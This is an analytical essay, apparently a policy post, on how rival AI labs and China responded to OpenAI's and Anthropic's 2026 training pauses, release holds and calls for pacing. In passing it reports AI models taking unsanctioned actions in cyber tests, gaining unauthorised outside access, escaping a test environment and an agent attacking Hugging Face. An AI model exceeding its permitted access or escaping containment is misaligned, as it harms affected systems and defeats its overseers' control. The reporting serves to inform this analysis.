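On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its RL pause, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a bit of a "script flip", because Anthropic had traditionally been more publicly cautious. It also said the two companies might now release models on different timetables while both prepared to sell shares. A commentator quoted on thezvi was surprised that OpenAI was the first to slow down publicly for safety reasons.

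Anthropic paused some RL training for several weeks that summer but disclosed this only on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Because of that timing, it could look as if the company had changed its mind and matched OpenAI.

The dates make it unlikely that Anthropic's hold was a response to OpenAI's. If "several" means at least three, Anthropic's hold began by 10 August, more than a week before OpenAI announced its own. It may already have been in force when Anthropic said that it didn't need to pause its most capable models.

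Anthropic also had problems to fix. Its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, after staff accidentally left them connected to the internet. The UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in cyber tests. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

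OpenAI may still have influenced Anthropic through the accidental Hugging Face attack, if not through the pause. A source told Axios that the attack had started a broader change in how the AI labs thought about scaling safely. If OpenAI had caused the same attack and carried on training, Anthropic would probably have done much the same, since its hold apparently began before anyone outside OpenAI had heard of the RL pause.

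A voluntary federal review of new models could also have slowed both companies. They were preparing for it, but the government had not published the details.

Anthropic kept launching models. It released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model* (2026), and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). The second launch came two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's September pause. OpenAI had not yet made the pause public, so Anthropic can't have been taking advantage of it unless it had heard privately.

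### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's timing looks the most opportunistic. It announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, two days after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and one day before OpenAI resumed training (9to5Google, 2026, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*). Google restricted access to the model at first.

Google can't have trained a frontier model in the ten days after OpenAI's agent got onto the internet. Even the six weeks since 18 August would have been very short, given that GPT-4 took about three months to train. Google could have brought its announcement forward without doing extra research, but there is no public evidence that it did.

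Google also had reasons to hurry that were unrelated to a pause. In August, Siegler judged that Google had caught up with its competitors and then fallen behind again. Its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, had proposed in July that the industry create a body to test frontier models. Google's conduct did not contradict his proposal, because a company can support shared testing and still release models as fast as it can.

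On 15 September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He seems to have been arguing that a collective slowdown is unnecessary because companies can hold back individual models when they need to.

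Meta's delay, like Anthropic's, probably had an internal cause. Axios reported that Meta had also seen a model escape its test environment. Zuckerberg's remarks suggest he wanted credit for the delay, and if Meta had been following OpenAI, he would have had little reason to hide it.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* presented Meta as speeding up while OpenAI slowed down. Meta had released Muse Glimmer, which anyone can download, on 10 August, according to the Hindustan Times. That was three days after OpenAI slowed Astra's release and eight days before it announced the RL pause, so Meta must have finished most of the work before either announcement.

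Musk made the most encouraging statement of any rival, but it did not commit xAI to delaying a run or withholding a model. After Amodei published his first essay on pacing the frontier on 12 September, Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's report on the endorsements (2026). xAI's latest release, Grok 4.6, had come out on 12 August, too early to be a response to the RL pause, according to the date in 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026), whose title uses the company's newer name. We can't say whether xAI changed its pace after Musk's post without knowing what it was training.

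### Altman's support for a joint slowdown

Altman went further than Musk, but he too wanted other companies to act. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that when he announced the RL pause in August, he called for industry-wide safety standards and said OpenAI would keep working on safety on its own in the meantime. Siddiqui, citing Bloomberg, reported that in the second week of September he told staff OpenAI could coordinate a voluntary slowdown with other labs. Altman admitted that competitors might refuse.

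On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, Altman publicly backed pacing. He said it would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He also promised to admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic had, but this did not commit OpenAI to slowing down.

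Altman also complained that AI companies didn't understand one another's development practices well enough, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI added to that uncertainty in October, when it belatedly announced that it had resumed training.

It is also unclear how many companies had agreed to anything. Axios wrote that all the frontier AI companies had "joined forces" to sign a public letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Siegler more cautiously described calls by some of the labs, or at least by some of their employees. A competitor can learn about opinion inside a company from an employee's signature, but very little about what its managers will do.

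### What the pauses cost OpenAI

OpenAI said that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not quantify the delays. Its president, Greg Brockman, gave a partial measure when he said the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today. Both statements come from a company that benefits from appearing to have made sacrifices, so independent measures would be more useful.

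OpenAI announced on 7 August that it was slowing Astra's release, and launched the model about four weeks later, in early September. The slowdown therefore delayed the launch by at most four weeks, and by less if Astra wasn't ready on 7 August. The halts in July might have added to the delay. GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer loss, because customers didn't get a model that OpenAI had planned to sell them in October.

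OpenAI lost ground on benchmarks, but not because of a pause. On 7 September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 53 points at the top of the Intelligence Index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. By 29 September, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Anthropic launched that model only two days after OpenAI's second pause began, and before the public knew about the pause, so Anthropic would have taken the lead anyway. OpenAI might have regained it with GPT-6.1 Astra, but nobody outside the company knows how that model would have scored. Anthropic took the lead even though it had also stopped some of its own training over the summer.

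There is no sign that customers left OpenAI. It had to turn away new Pro subscribers, and on 29 September Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. A mid-August report had put it at more than $40 billion, and a jump that large in six weeks suggests the two figures may not be comparable. Neither figure measures market share, so rivals could have grown even faster.

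The new monitoring that OpenAI has kept in place since the pauses may slow its research more than the pauses themselves did. The company estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, so without extra chips OpenAI would have to do about 17% less of that activity. The RL pause and the September pause lasted 25 days in total. If OpenAI stopped all its research on those days, and if it monitored all its research this way, the monitoring would set it back as much as both pauses within about five months.

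Neither assumption is realistic, and they bias the comparison between the pauses and the monitoring overhead in opposite directions. OpenAI kept some work going during the pauses, so they slowed its research less, and much of its research doesn't need this monitoring, so the overhead is smaller too. Still, a rival that wanted to match OpenAI would have to accept a similar overhead, which is harder than stopping for two weeks. A rival that didn't accept it would gain a little every day without appearing to take advantage of a pause.

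### How many rivals responded

| Rival | What its leaders said | What it did | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No pause needed, then called for slower development | Stopped some training, released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Slowed for its own reasons |
| Google | Proposed a body to test frontier models | Announced Gemini 4 Argon | Kept its usual pace |
| Meta | An industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary | Delayed a Muse model, released Muse Glimmer | Slowed for its own reasons |
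| xAI | "Dario is right" | Released Grok 4.6 before the RL pause became public | Kept its usual pace, on thin evidence |

None of the four rivals is known to have matched OpenAI's pauses, and none is known to have sped up because of them. We can be fairly confident that none matched the pauses, because a company that had followed OpenAI would want to say so, to earn credit and to encourage OpenAI to continue. Some companies may have kept quiet because of the consumers' lawsuit, but Altman, Amodei and Musk were willing to endorse pacing in public.

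We should be much less confident that nobody accelerated, since a company that did would want to hide it, and its products wouldn't reveal the decision for some time. A rival that began a new pretraining run on 18 August and took about nine months to train and test the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, would release it in about May 2027. Extra RL training could improve an existing model within weeks or months, but outsiders can't tell how much RL training a company had planned before OpenAI paused.

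The pauses were also a weak test of how rivals would respond to a long halt with a known end date. One was probably over before anyone outside OpenAI heard of it, and another ended four days after the news came out. A rival would have had little time to reorganise its research in response to either, whether to slow down or to catch up.

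## What did rivals do when Anthropic held back models and delayed training?

Besides pausing RL training in the summer, Anthropic slowed down two other times in 2026. From February to June it kept its new Mythos models off general sale, and in the autumn it postponed pretraining its next model. OpenAI had caught up by September. When Amodei publicised the autumn delay on 30 November, OpenAI proposed shared limits the same day but announced no delay of its own, and Google showed no sign of slowing down.

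### The months before Mythos went on sale

Amodei explained the first slowdown on 21 October, in a reply to a critic on X, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin had listed nine of Anthropic's actions that he found hard to reconcile with its talk of safety. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that he said had made AI safer and cost the company money. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* on his blog, thezvi.

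Anthropic first had its Mythos models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Before that, it offered them only to a limited set of partners working on cyber defence. Amodei wrote that selling to everyone would have been "much more economically rational", but that the wait let many companies secure their systems before models with similar hacking skills became common.

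Competitors could react to the hold for only about two of its four months, because Anthropic didn't announce it until April. It then said that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June it put a model of the same class, Fable 5, on general sale, according to Freedom Bunker (2026).

The April announcement, like OpenAI's later warning about Astra, may have alarmed rivals as much as it reassured them, because they learned from it that Anthropic already had a model with such abilities. There is no public evidence that any company sped up for this reason.

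Amodei thinks the hold used up much of Anthropic's lead of several months, but he didn't say exactly how long the lead was or who caught up. If Anthropic was six months ahead in February, a four-month hold left it two months as the only company selling such a model, and if it was four months ahead or less, it had none.

Either way, the loss was mostly commercial, because Anthropic's staff could still use Mythos in their own research.

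OpenAI described Astra's hacking abilities in similar terms on 7 August, six months after Anthropic first had Mythos. By 7 September Astra was level with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI may have matched Mythos on some tasks earlier, so by that measure it took at most seven months to catch up.

OpenAI probably did not build Astra because Anthropic was holding back. OpenAI took about nine months to train and test GPT-4, and on that schedule it would have started Astra in about December 2025, before Mythos existed. Developers work faster now, so it may have started later. But even if it had started on the day of Anthropic's April announcement, it would have had only about five months to train and test Astra.

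A Chinese model also came close. Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, Constantin reported.

Rivals appear to have limited access to their own models, as Anthropic had. OpenAI slowed Astra's release because of its hacking abilities, and Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon at first. But OpenAI's own policy required it to act once a model might have reached the Critical level, and there is no public evidence that Google took the idea from Anthropic. If Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos influenced either company, it probably did so by showing that a developer could delay selling a model and still do well.

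### Which of Anthropic's sacrifices did rivals copy?

Other items on Amodei's list are better evidence of how competitors treat restraint. To keep its models from helping anyone make a weapon, Anthropic blocks so many biology questions that biologists joke about it. Amodei wrote that competitors sometimes "sell against us" by advertising their own models as more permissive. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, Anthropic was still the only frontier company that refused to sell its services to companies controlled from China.

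In both cases Anthropic gave up sales and its rivals didn't follow. In the first case, some of them used its restraint to win customers. OpenAI did follow when Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, making the same promise a day later, but promising access doesn't require giving up sales. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading AI companies, later recommended similar steps across the industry.

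These examples fit poorly with Amodei's claim that other companies almost always become interested in a practice once recruits praise it. But he was trying to prove that Anthropic's choices were expensive, which gave him a reason to pick ones that nobody had copied, so we can't use his list to estimate how often rivals copy Anthropic's other choices.

Calvin's list may matter just as much to a rival. It included computing deals worth $500 billion, an in-house chip team and the rewritten safety policy. In that rewrite, Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei replied that the computing deals and chip team were ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, and that the policy needed to be more flexible.

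Anthropic had also commented, after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better, and in a footnote to his November essay he takes the milder view that a company can still set an example when it isn't in the lead. A competitor that remembered the first statement would expect Anthropic to end any slowdown that was about to make it lose first place.

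Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic made substantial sacrifices, but he thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations left it little choice, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. That makes even a large sacrifice harder for rivals to interpret.

### What Anthropic gave up in the autumn

Rivals could have known about the training delay five weeks before Amodei's essay, because the prospectus of 26 October mentioned it. According to Freedom Bunker, the prospectus also called a continuous, overlapping release schedule essential to staying at the frontier. If Anthropic develops several models at once, it can postpone one training run without an immediate gap in its products.

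Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but only vetted organisations could use Mythos. "We called for pacing, not pausing," said Dianne Penn, who manages Anthropic's research products.

The essay added two limits to the training delay, and a rival could exploit each of the three in a different way. The delay gives competitors a chance to narrow the technical gap. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei says in a note that smaller-scale research will make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it. He gave no figure, so the net loss could be one week or five.

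A rival would gain much less from the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. Researchers can still use the previous model during those two weeks. If the new model would make their work 20% faster, they would fall behind by 2.8 days of work at the old pace, which takes a little over two days to make up at the new one. If it would make them 50% faster, the wait would set them back just under five days.

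Other developers could adopt the same rule without giving up much of their position, but none is known to have done so. They would give up more if new models start to improve research by larger amounts, so a company that wanted to copy the rule would lose the least by doing so now.

Anthropic is holding back some new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. This gives rivals their quickest opportunity, because they could win its customers without doing any research. According to Freedom Bunker, people familiar with internal debates said in late November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more capable than anything they had sold, and considered them too dangerous to release. If that is right, OpenAI could take advantage within days by releasing a model it has already built. But it would risk the harm it feared, and Anthropic might respond by releasing its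 own.

### OpenAI's answer on the same day

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published their own, which Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, described as echoing Amodei's concerns. They wanted limits, which society could relax over time, on how far superintelligence may surpass people. They wanted developers to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also defended competition, saying it drives progress and helps to prevent a concentration of power.

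OpenAI's ideas had taken shape before Amodei's announcement. Its chief scientist had proposed limits based partly on perplexity eight days earlier, on 22 November, and the essay recommended perplexity, alongside other tests, as the most promising basis for the thresholds. Altman and Brockman may have chosen the day to join Amodei's campaign or to compete with it for attention, but they probably did not work out their position within hours in response to Anthropic's delayed training run.

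Their essay also gave a reason for not going further. OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards, and it had paused in September at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Like Pichai's reply to the 2023 letter, this reason doesn't show whether the company distrusts its rivals or just wants to continue.

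Altman wrote on X that limiting superintelligence was "not a natural position" for him, and that he loved technological acceleration but loved people more. His support is somewhat more convincing because it goes against his usual interests. But he proposed a limit on systems that don't exist yet and called it a high-level idea whose details would matter a great deal, so OpenAI gave up nothing by endorsing it.

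In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley suggested why a worried company might refuse to stop alone. If its leaders think a good outcome is 80% likely when they build advanced AI quickly but only 60% likely when a competitor does, they will expect stopping to lower the odds.

We can extend his example to compare a short delay with a long one. Suppose the company has an even chance of getting there first, and the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%. A long pause that cuts its chance of being first to 25% lowers the chance of a good outcome to 65%. The pause is then worthwhile only if the added safety raises that chance by more than five percentage points, whoever gets there first. A short delay that cuts the company's chance of being first from 50% to 48% lowers the chance of a good outcome by only 0.4 points, so a modest improvement in safety would justify it.

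OpenAI's leaders may well reason the same way and consider their own company the safer one. Both companies would then accept short delays and refuse long ones, as they did in 2026. This is a reason to expect rivals to match small slowdowns even if they would never match a large one, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI has not matched this slowdown.

Competitors also can't tell how Amodei would act if everyone else agreed to stop. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties joined. His answer would show whether Anthropic's leaders want mutual restraint or only object to losing. Amodei also rejects a pause because he thinks AI has great benefits and developers can build it safely, so he might refuse even if everyone else agreed.

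### Google and the critics

Google did not publicly respond to Amodei's essay in its first days. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, had just told the Financial Times that "being at the frontier is priority zero". Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reported the interview hours before the essay made the news. The interview shows what Google intended before it knew the details of Anthropic's delay, so it is not evidence of how Google reacted.

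Kavukcuoglu attributed Google's recent gains to AI models that help build their successors. Anthropic is trying to slow that process with its 14-day wait, and Google has announced no equivalent. But Kavukcuoglu said people would continue to oversee the process, because he was concerned about losing control as the systems become more capable.

He took over from Demis Hassabis in August, a month after Hassabis proposed an industry body to test frontier models. The change of leader makes that proposal weaker evidence that Google would support a slowdown.

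Google was also well placed to win customers from Anthropic. Gemini 4 Neon, released twelve days before the essay, had attracted more daily users on the Gemini app and the Antigravity coding platform than Google's other models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Kavukcuoglu said people were ready to switch platforms when they saw something that worked better. He gave no user numbers or market shares, so we can't tell how many of Neon's users came from competitors rather than from older Gemini models.

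Some of Amodei's critics in the industry worried more about the law he proposed than about the delay. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He thought rules for frontier labs would let incumbents keep others out, and he objected that the essay discussed aligning AI at length but not aligning the officials who would control it. Neither criticism is evidence of whether a founder like Le Pogam would use Anthropic's delay to gain ground.

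Another critic, on X, took the delay as a sign that Anthropic had missed its own schedule and wanted the government to make competitors wait. He thought Anthropic was trying to catch up, whereas Le Pogam thought it was protecting its lead. A rival could take either view, but only the belief that Anthropic was behind would give it much confidence that it could overtake Anthropic.

### Did investors think the delay was costly?

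Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay and closed at $106.45, according to ABC News. The rise is weak evidence that investors rewarded the delay, because funds that follow MSCI's indexes had to buy the shares that day.

The timing of the rise fits index buying at least as well. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reported that the shares had gained about 11% on the previous trading day and were more than 3% higher before the market opened on 30 November. They were up about 7% during the morning, when the delay made headlines. More than half of the day's gain therefore came later, and MSCI was due to add the stock at the close.

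Investors had also known about the delay since the prospectus, so the $83 price at which Anthropic sold its shares should already have reflected the expected cost. They learned from the essay how long the delay would last and what the other limits were, but they may have cared more about the index.

One day's movement means little for a stock this volatile. The German article *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) gives a low of $73.85 on 25 November and a high of $123.20 on 3 December, a rise of 67% in eight days. The shares rose 8.3% on 3 December, the day Nasdaq announced that it would add them to the Nasdaq 100, its index of 100 large companies.

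The share price weakens the case against slowing down for managers at a rival who might fear that investors would punish any delay, since investors did not sell heavily in this case. Managers who wanted to match Anthropic could point to that, but they should expect a different reaction to a delay that threatened this year's sales.

### How to tell whether rivals match or exploit the delay

Rivals' conduct will be easier to judge if observers decide in advance what would count as a response. The table lists four things outsiders could track over the coming months.

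| What to watch | Sign of matching | Sign of catching up | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models already built but not on sale | Rivals wait until they can detect misuse better | A rival releases its strongest model while Anthropic's is on hold | The rival's safeguards may have been ready first |
| Use of new models in research | A rival adopts a waiting period that evaluators can check | A rival shortens the time before it uses a new model | Hardly any of this is visible outside |
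| Testing before release | Outside testers get as long as before, or longer | Testers get less time than they did earlier in 2026 | Better tools can make tests quicker |
| Customers | Rivals don't advertise looser safeguards | Anthropic steadily loses share for several months | Price cuts and better products also move customers |

Release dates will be a poor guide to how rivals responded for much of 2027, because a model that a rival began pretraining in response to the essay might not go on sale until about September of that year. Companies also time launches to compete for attention. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so it must have had the model ready.

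A response to Anthropic's release hold could show up much sooner. Anthropic is now a public company, so its quarterly results would show whether its revenue growth had slowed. Concluding that rivals had benefited would also require comparable figures for Google's and OpenAI's AI products over the same months. Rankings on a single day, or one launch that attracts many new users, wouldn't be enough.

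A matching response would be easier to recognise if a competitor cited Anthropic's delay as a reason for its own, or offered to delay a training run if others did. Vague support for pacing wouldn't count, since Altman and Musk both endorsed pacing in September.

Anthropic's decision in January may be the best test of how competitors respond. If it starts the training run on time, they will have had about six weeks after the essay to respond, which is too short for most changes of plan. If it extends the delay, they will know the slowdown is longer than they had assumed, and any that were waiting to see whether Anthropic was serious will have to decide what to do.

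## How have Chinese developers and the Chinese government responded?

The most common objection to slowing American AI companies is that Chinese companies would overtake them. American officials gave the same warning in 2023. President Trump made this argument on the weekend Amodei published his first essay on pacing. He told reporters that the United States was leading and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, also opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States.

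Trump also has a quarrel with Anthropic, and on 14 September he mocked Amodei for pretending to be a "perfect little angel". TheWrap's *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart…'* traced the hostility to Anthropic's refusal to remove safety restrictions for the Department of Defense. We can't tell how much his answer reflected his views on China and how much it reflected who was asking.

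Trump's adviser David Sacks told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and said they needed nobody's permission. The administration therefore left companies free to pause but would not make their competitors join them.

Amodei thinks American companies can slow down by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, but will fall behind if they slow down by more. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that anyone in Washington would ever consider the lead large enough. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that nobody there had a clear answer when Qian asked how far ahead was far enough. WKAR reported that Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, would avoid the problem by negotiating with China to freeze the training and release of new models.

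### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best models of any kind, using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the world's leading model had not been significantly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months, or six months if an open model counts as having caught up only when its score is higher.

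Chinese companies made the strongest open-weight models in that period. In April, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored about 152, slightly more than Alibaba's and Zhipu's latest models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored about 153 five months earlier.

Epoch also found that the best open model was eight points behind on average, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. A follower that took as long as OpenAI to gain eight points would be much more than four months behind.

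The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes a narrower comparison, testing models on hacking tasks. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Hacking ability led Anthropic to hold back Mythos and OpenAI to slow the release of Astra, so the AISI figure probably matters more to the two companies' decisions.

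Chinese models can look much closer to American ones on general benchmarks than they are at hacking. In May, Amodei said China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks.

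Public benchmarks may generally understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared public benchmarks with private tests that developers can't train for, and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying that factor to Epoch's four-month gap would give nearly eight months. However, private testers often use outside hosting companies, which may run the Chinese models badly and make them look worse than they are.

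Epoch warns that its figure may also be too low because leading companies don't always release their best models. Anthropic, for example, kept Mythos off general sale until June. When an American company withholds a model, China can seem to catch up in public rankings without getting closer to the company's best model.

The table shows how long Chinese developers, at their usual pace, would take to close each gap if all the leading American companies slowed down.

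| Estimate | Gap, and the length of a complete halt that would close it | Time to close it if American companies worked at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, no significant difference | 4 months | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, higher score required | 6 months | 12 months |
| AISI, hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months | 8 to 14 months |
| Amodei, most dangerous cyber capabilities | 6 to 12 months | 12 to 24 months |

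Anthropic's six-week delay is far too short to close any of these gaps, and it hardly affects the national lead while OpenAI and Google keep going. If all three stopped all work for six weeks, a four-month lead would fall to about two and a half months. The argument that pausing helps China catch up is therefore a weak objection to one company's pause, but a much stronger one to a long pause that the others match. OpenAI and Google can cite it as a respectable reason not to match Anthropic, whether or not they are worried about China.

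### Could Chinese companies speed up?

A Chinese developer would need more chips to take advantage of a pause by working faster. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). American export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy, and China's own chip industry is behind. Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud, but Epoch AI thinks the gap with American companies is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

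Qian sees limits to the other advantages that people say China has. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that is little help without advanced chips and memory. Some prominent researchers have returned from America, but of 100 Chinese-origin researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. China also has plenty of raw data, but Qian says Chinese and American companies mostly pretrain on the same internet text, and progress increasingly comes from later training stages that need specialised data.

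She makes a good case that a pause wouldn't set off a Chinese surge. But if American companies stopped for long enough, a Chinese company with few chips would close the gap even without a surge, by continuing its current work.

Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap with American AI may be widening. He would know his company's difficulties well, but he may also want sympathy from his government because the company is short of chips. One reason he might be right is that American companies use their best models to speed up their own research. A pause that delays products but lets that research continue would not help Chinese developers much.

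### How much Chinese models learn from American ones

An American pause could also slow Chinese companies by leaving them less to copy. Epoch AI points out that copying methods and training on a rival's outputs mainly help a company keep up. It would have to improve its own methods faster than companies with ten times the computing power to overtake them.

Competitors can copy a new method quickly. After OpenAI released o1, several companies produced their own reasoning models within months, some using several times less training computation. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a repeating cycle in which one frontier lab jumps ahead with a new kind of model, and the others work out what it did and close the gap. If that is right, followers would have plenty to copy if a halt came just after a breakthrough, but very little if it came late in the cycle.

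Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, and researchers have transferred much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 model to smaller models with about 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that training on a stronger model's outputs can cut the computing power a company needs several-fold. With a threefold saving, a company with a tenth of its rival's computing power would still be about 3.3 times behind in effective computing power, instead of ten times.

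Suppose Chinese companies are six months behind and every American company stops. For three months, the Chinese companies advance at their usual pace while they finish learning from what the Americans have already released. After that they have nothing new to copy and advance at half speed, so the remaining three months of progress take them six. They catch up after nine months instead of six.

Chinese developers might keep more than half their current pace if American developers halted. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that they do a lot of their own research and would continue it. But Chinese developers probably could not keep up their full pace. A long American halt could let them catch up, but pulling clearly ahead would be much harder.

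Epoch AI notes that American companies could also keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers, which would give Chinese developers less to train on. Anthropic did roughly that with Mythos.

### What Chinese companies did during the pauses

Chinese developers showed their intentions mostly through their releases. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, three days after OpenAI's agents finished attacking Hugging Face and a month before OpenAI announced its RL pause, so the launch can't have been a response to the pause. Moonshot must also have done nearly all the work on K3 before the attack.

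Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3 by 27 July. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model's safeguards didn't stop testers from using it to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public for months until it had better safeguards against such uses. The decisions aren't equivalent, because Kimi K3 was much weaker at the hardest tasks. Still, Moonshot did not take the same precaution, and a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

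WKAR's list of technology executives who said in September that they supported some kind of slowdown included no heads of Chinese companies. Chinese developers may have had less to slow down. If the British tests are right, DeepSeek and Zhipu were several months away from the abilities that worried the Americans, and neither had caused an accident like OpenAI's. A company that feels it is behind also has little reason to stop when the leader does, as Reagan argued about nuclear tests in 1985.

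Outsiders may soon find it harder to follow what Chinese developers are doing. In April, Epoch AI observed that Alibaba seemed to be moving towards closed releases. If other Chinese companies do the same, comparisons based on open models will measure the gap less accurately.

### How Beijing answered the call for pacing

China's foreign ministry responded two days after Amodei's essay of 12 September, calling his warning fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) presented the ministry's statement as a response to his call for curbs on China. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that used safety as cover for holding back China's AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times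 blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

Amodei gave Beijing specific grounds to object by asking Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Osgood would probably have expected these threats to spoil the offer of cooperation. Beijing would probably have condemned new chip restrictions whoever proposed them, so its reaction is weak evidence of what it thinks about slowing down.

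Amodei wrote that any agreement with China must have "ironclad verifiability" or be limited enough that cheating would not be a mortal military danger. That is a reasonable standard for a treaty, but it means neither side can do much until someone works out how to verify a limit on AI training.

### What the two governments have agreed

The Chinese and US governments have been more willing to talk than their public statements about Amodei's essay might suggest. Their negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September, and Chinese state media described the exchanges as candid and constructive (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

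Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the dialogue with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry still called it the China-US AI Dialogue and said its purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

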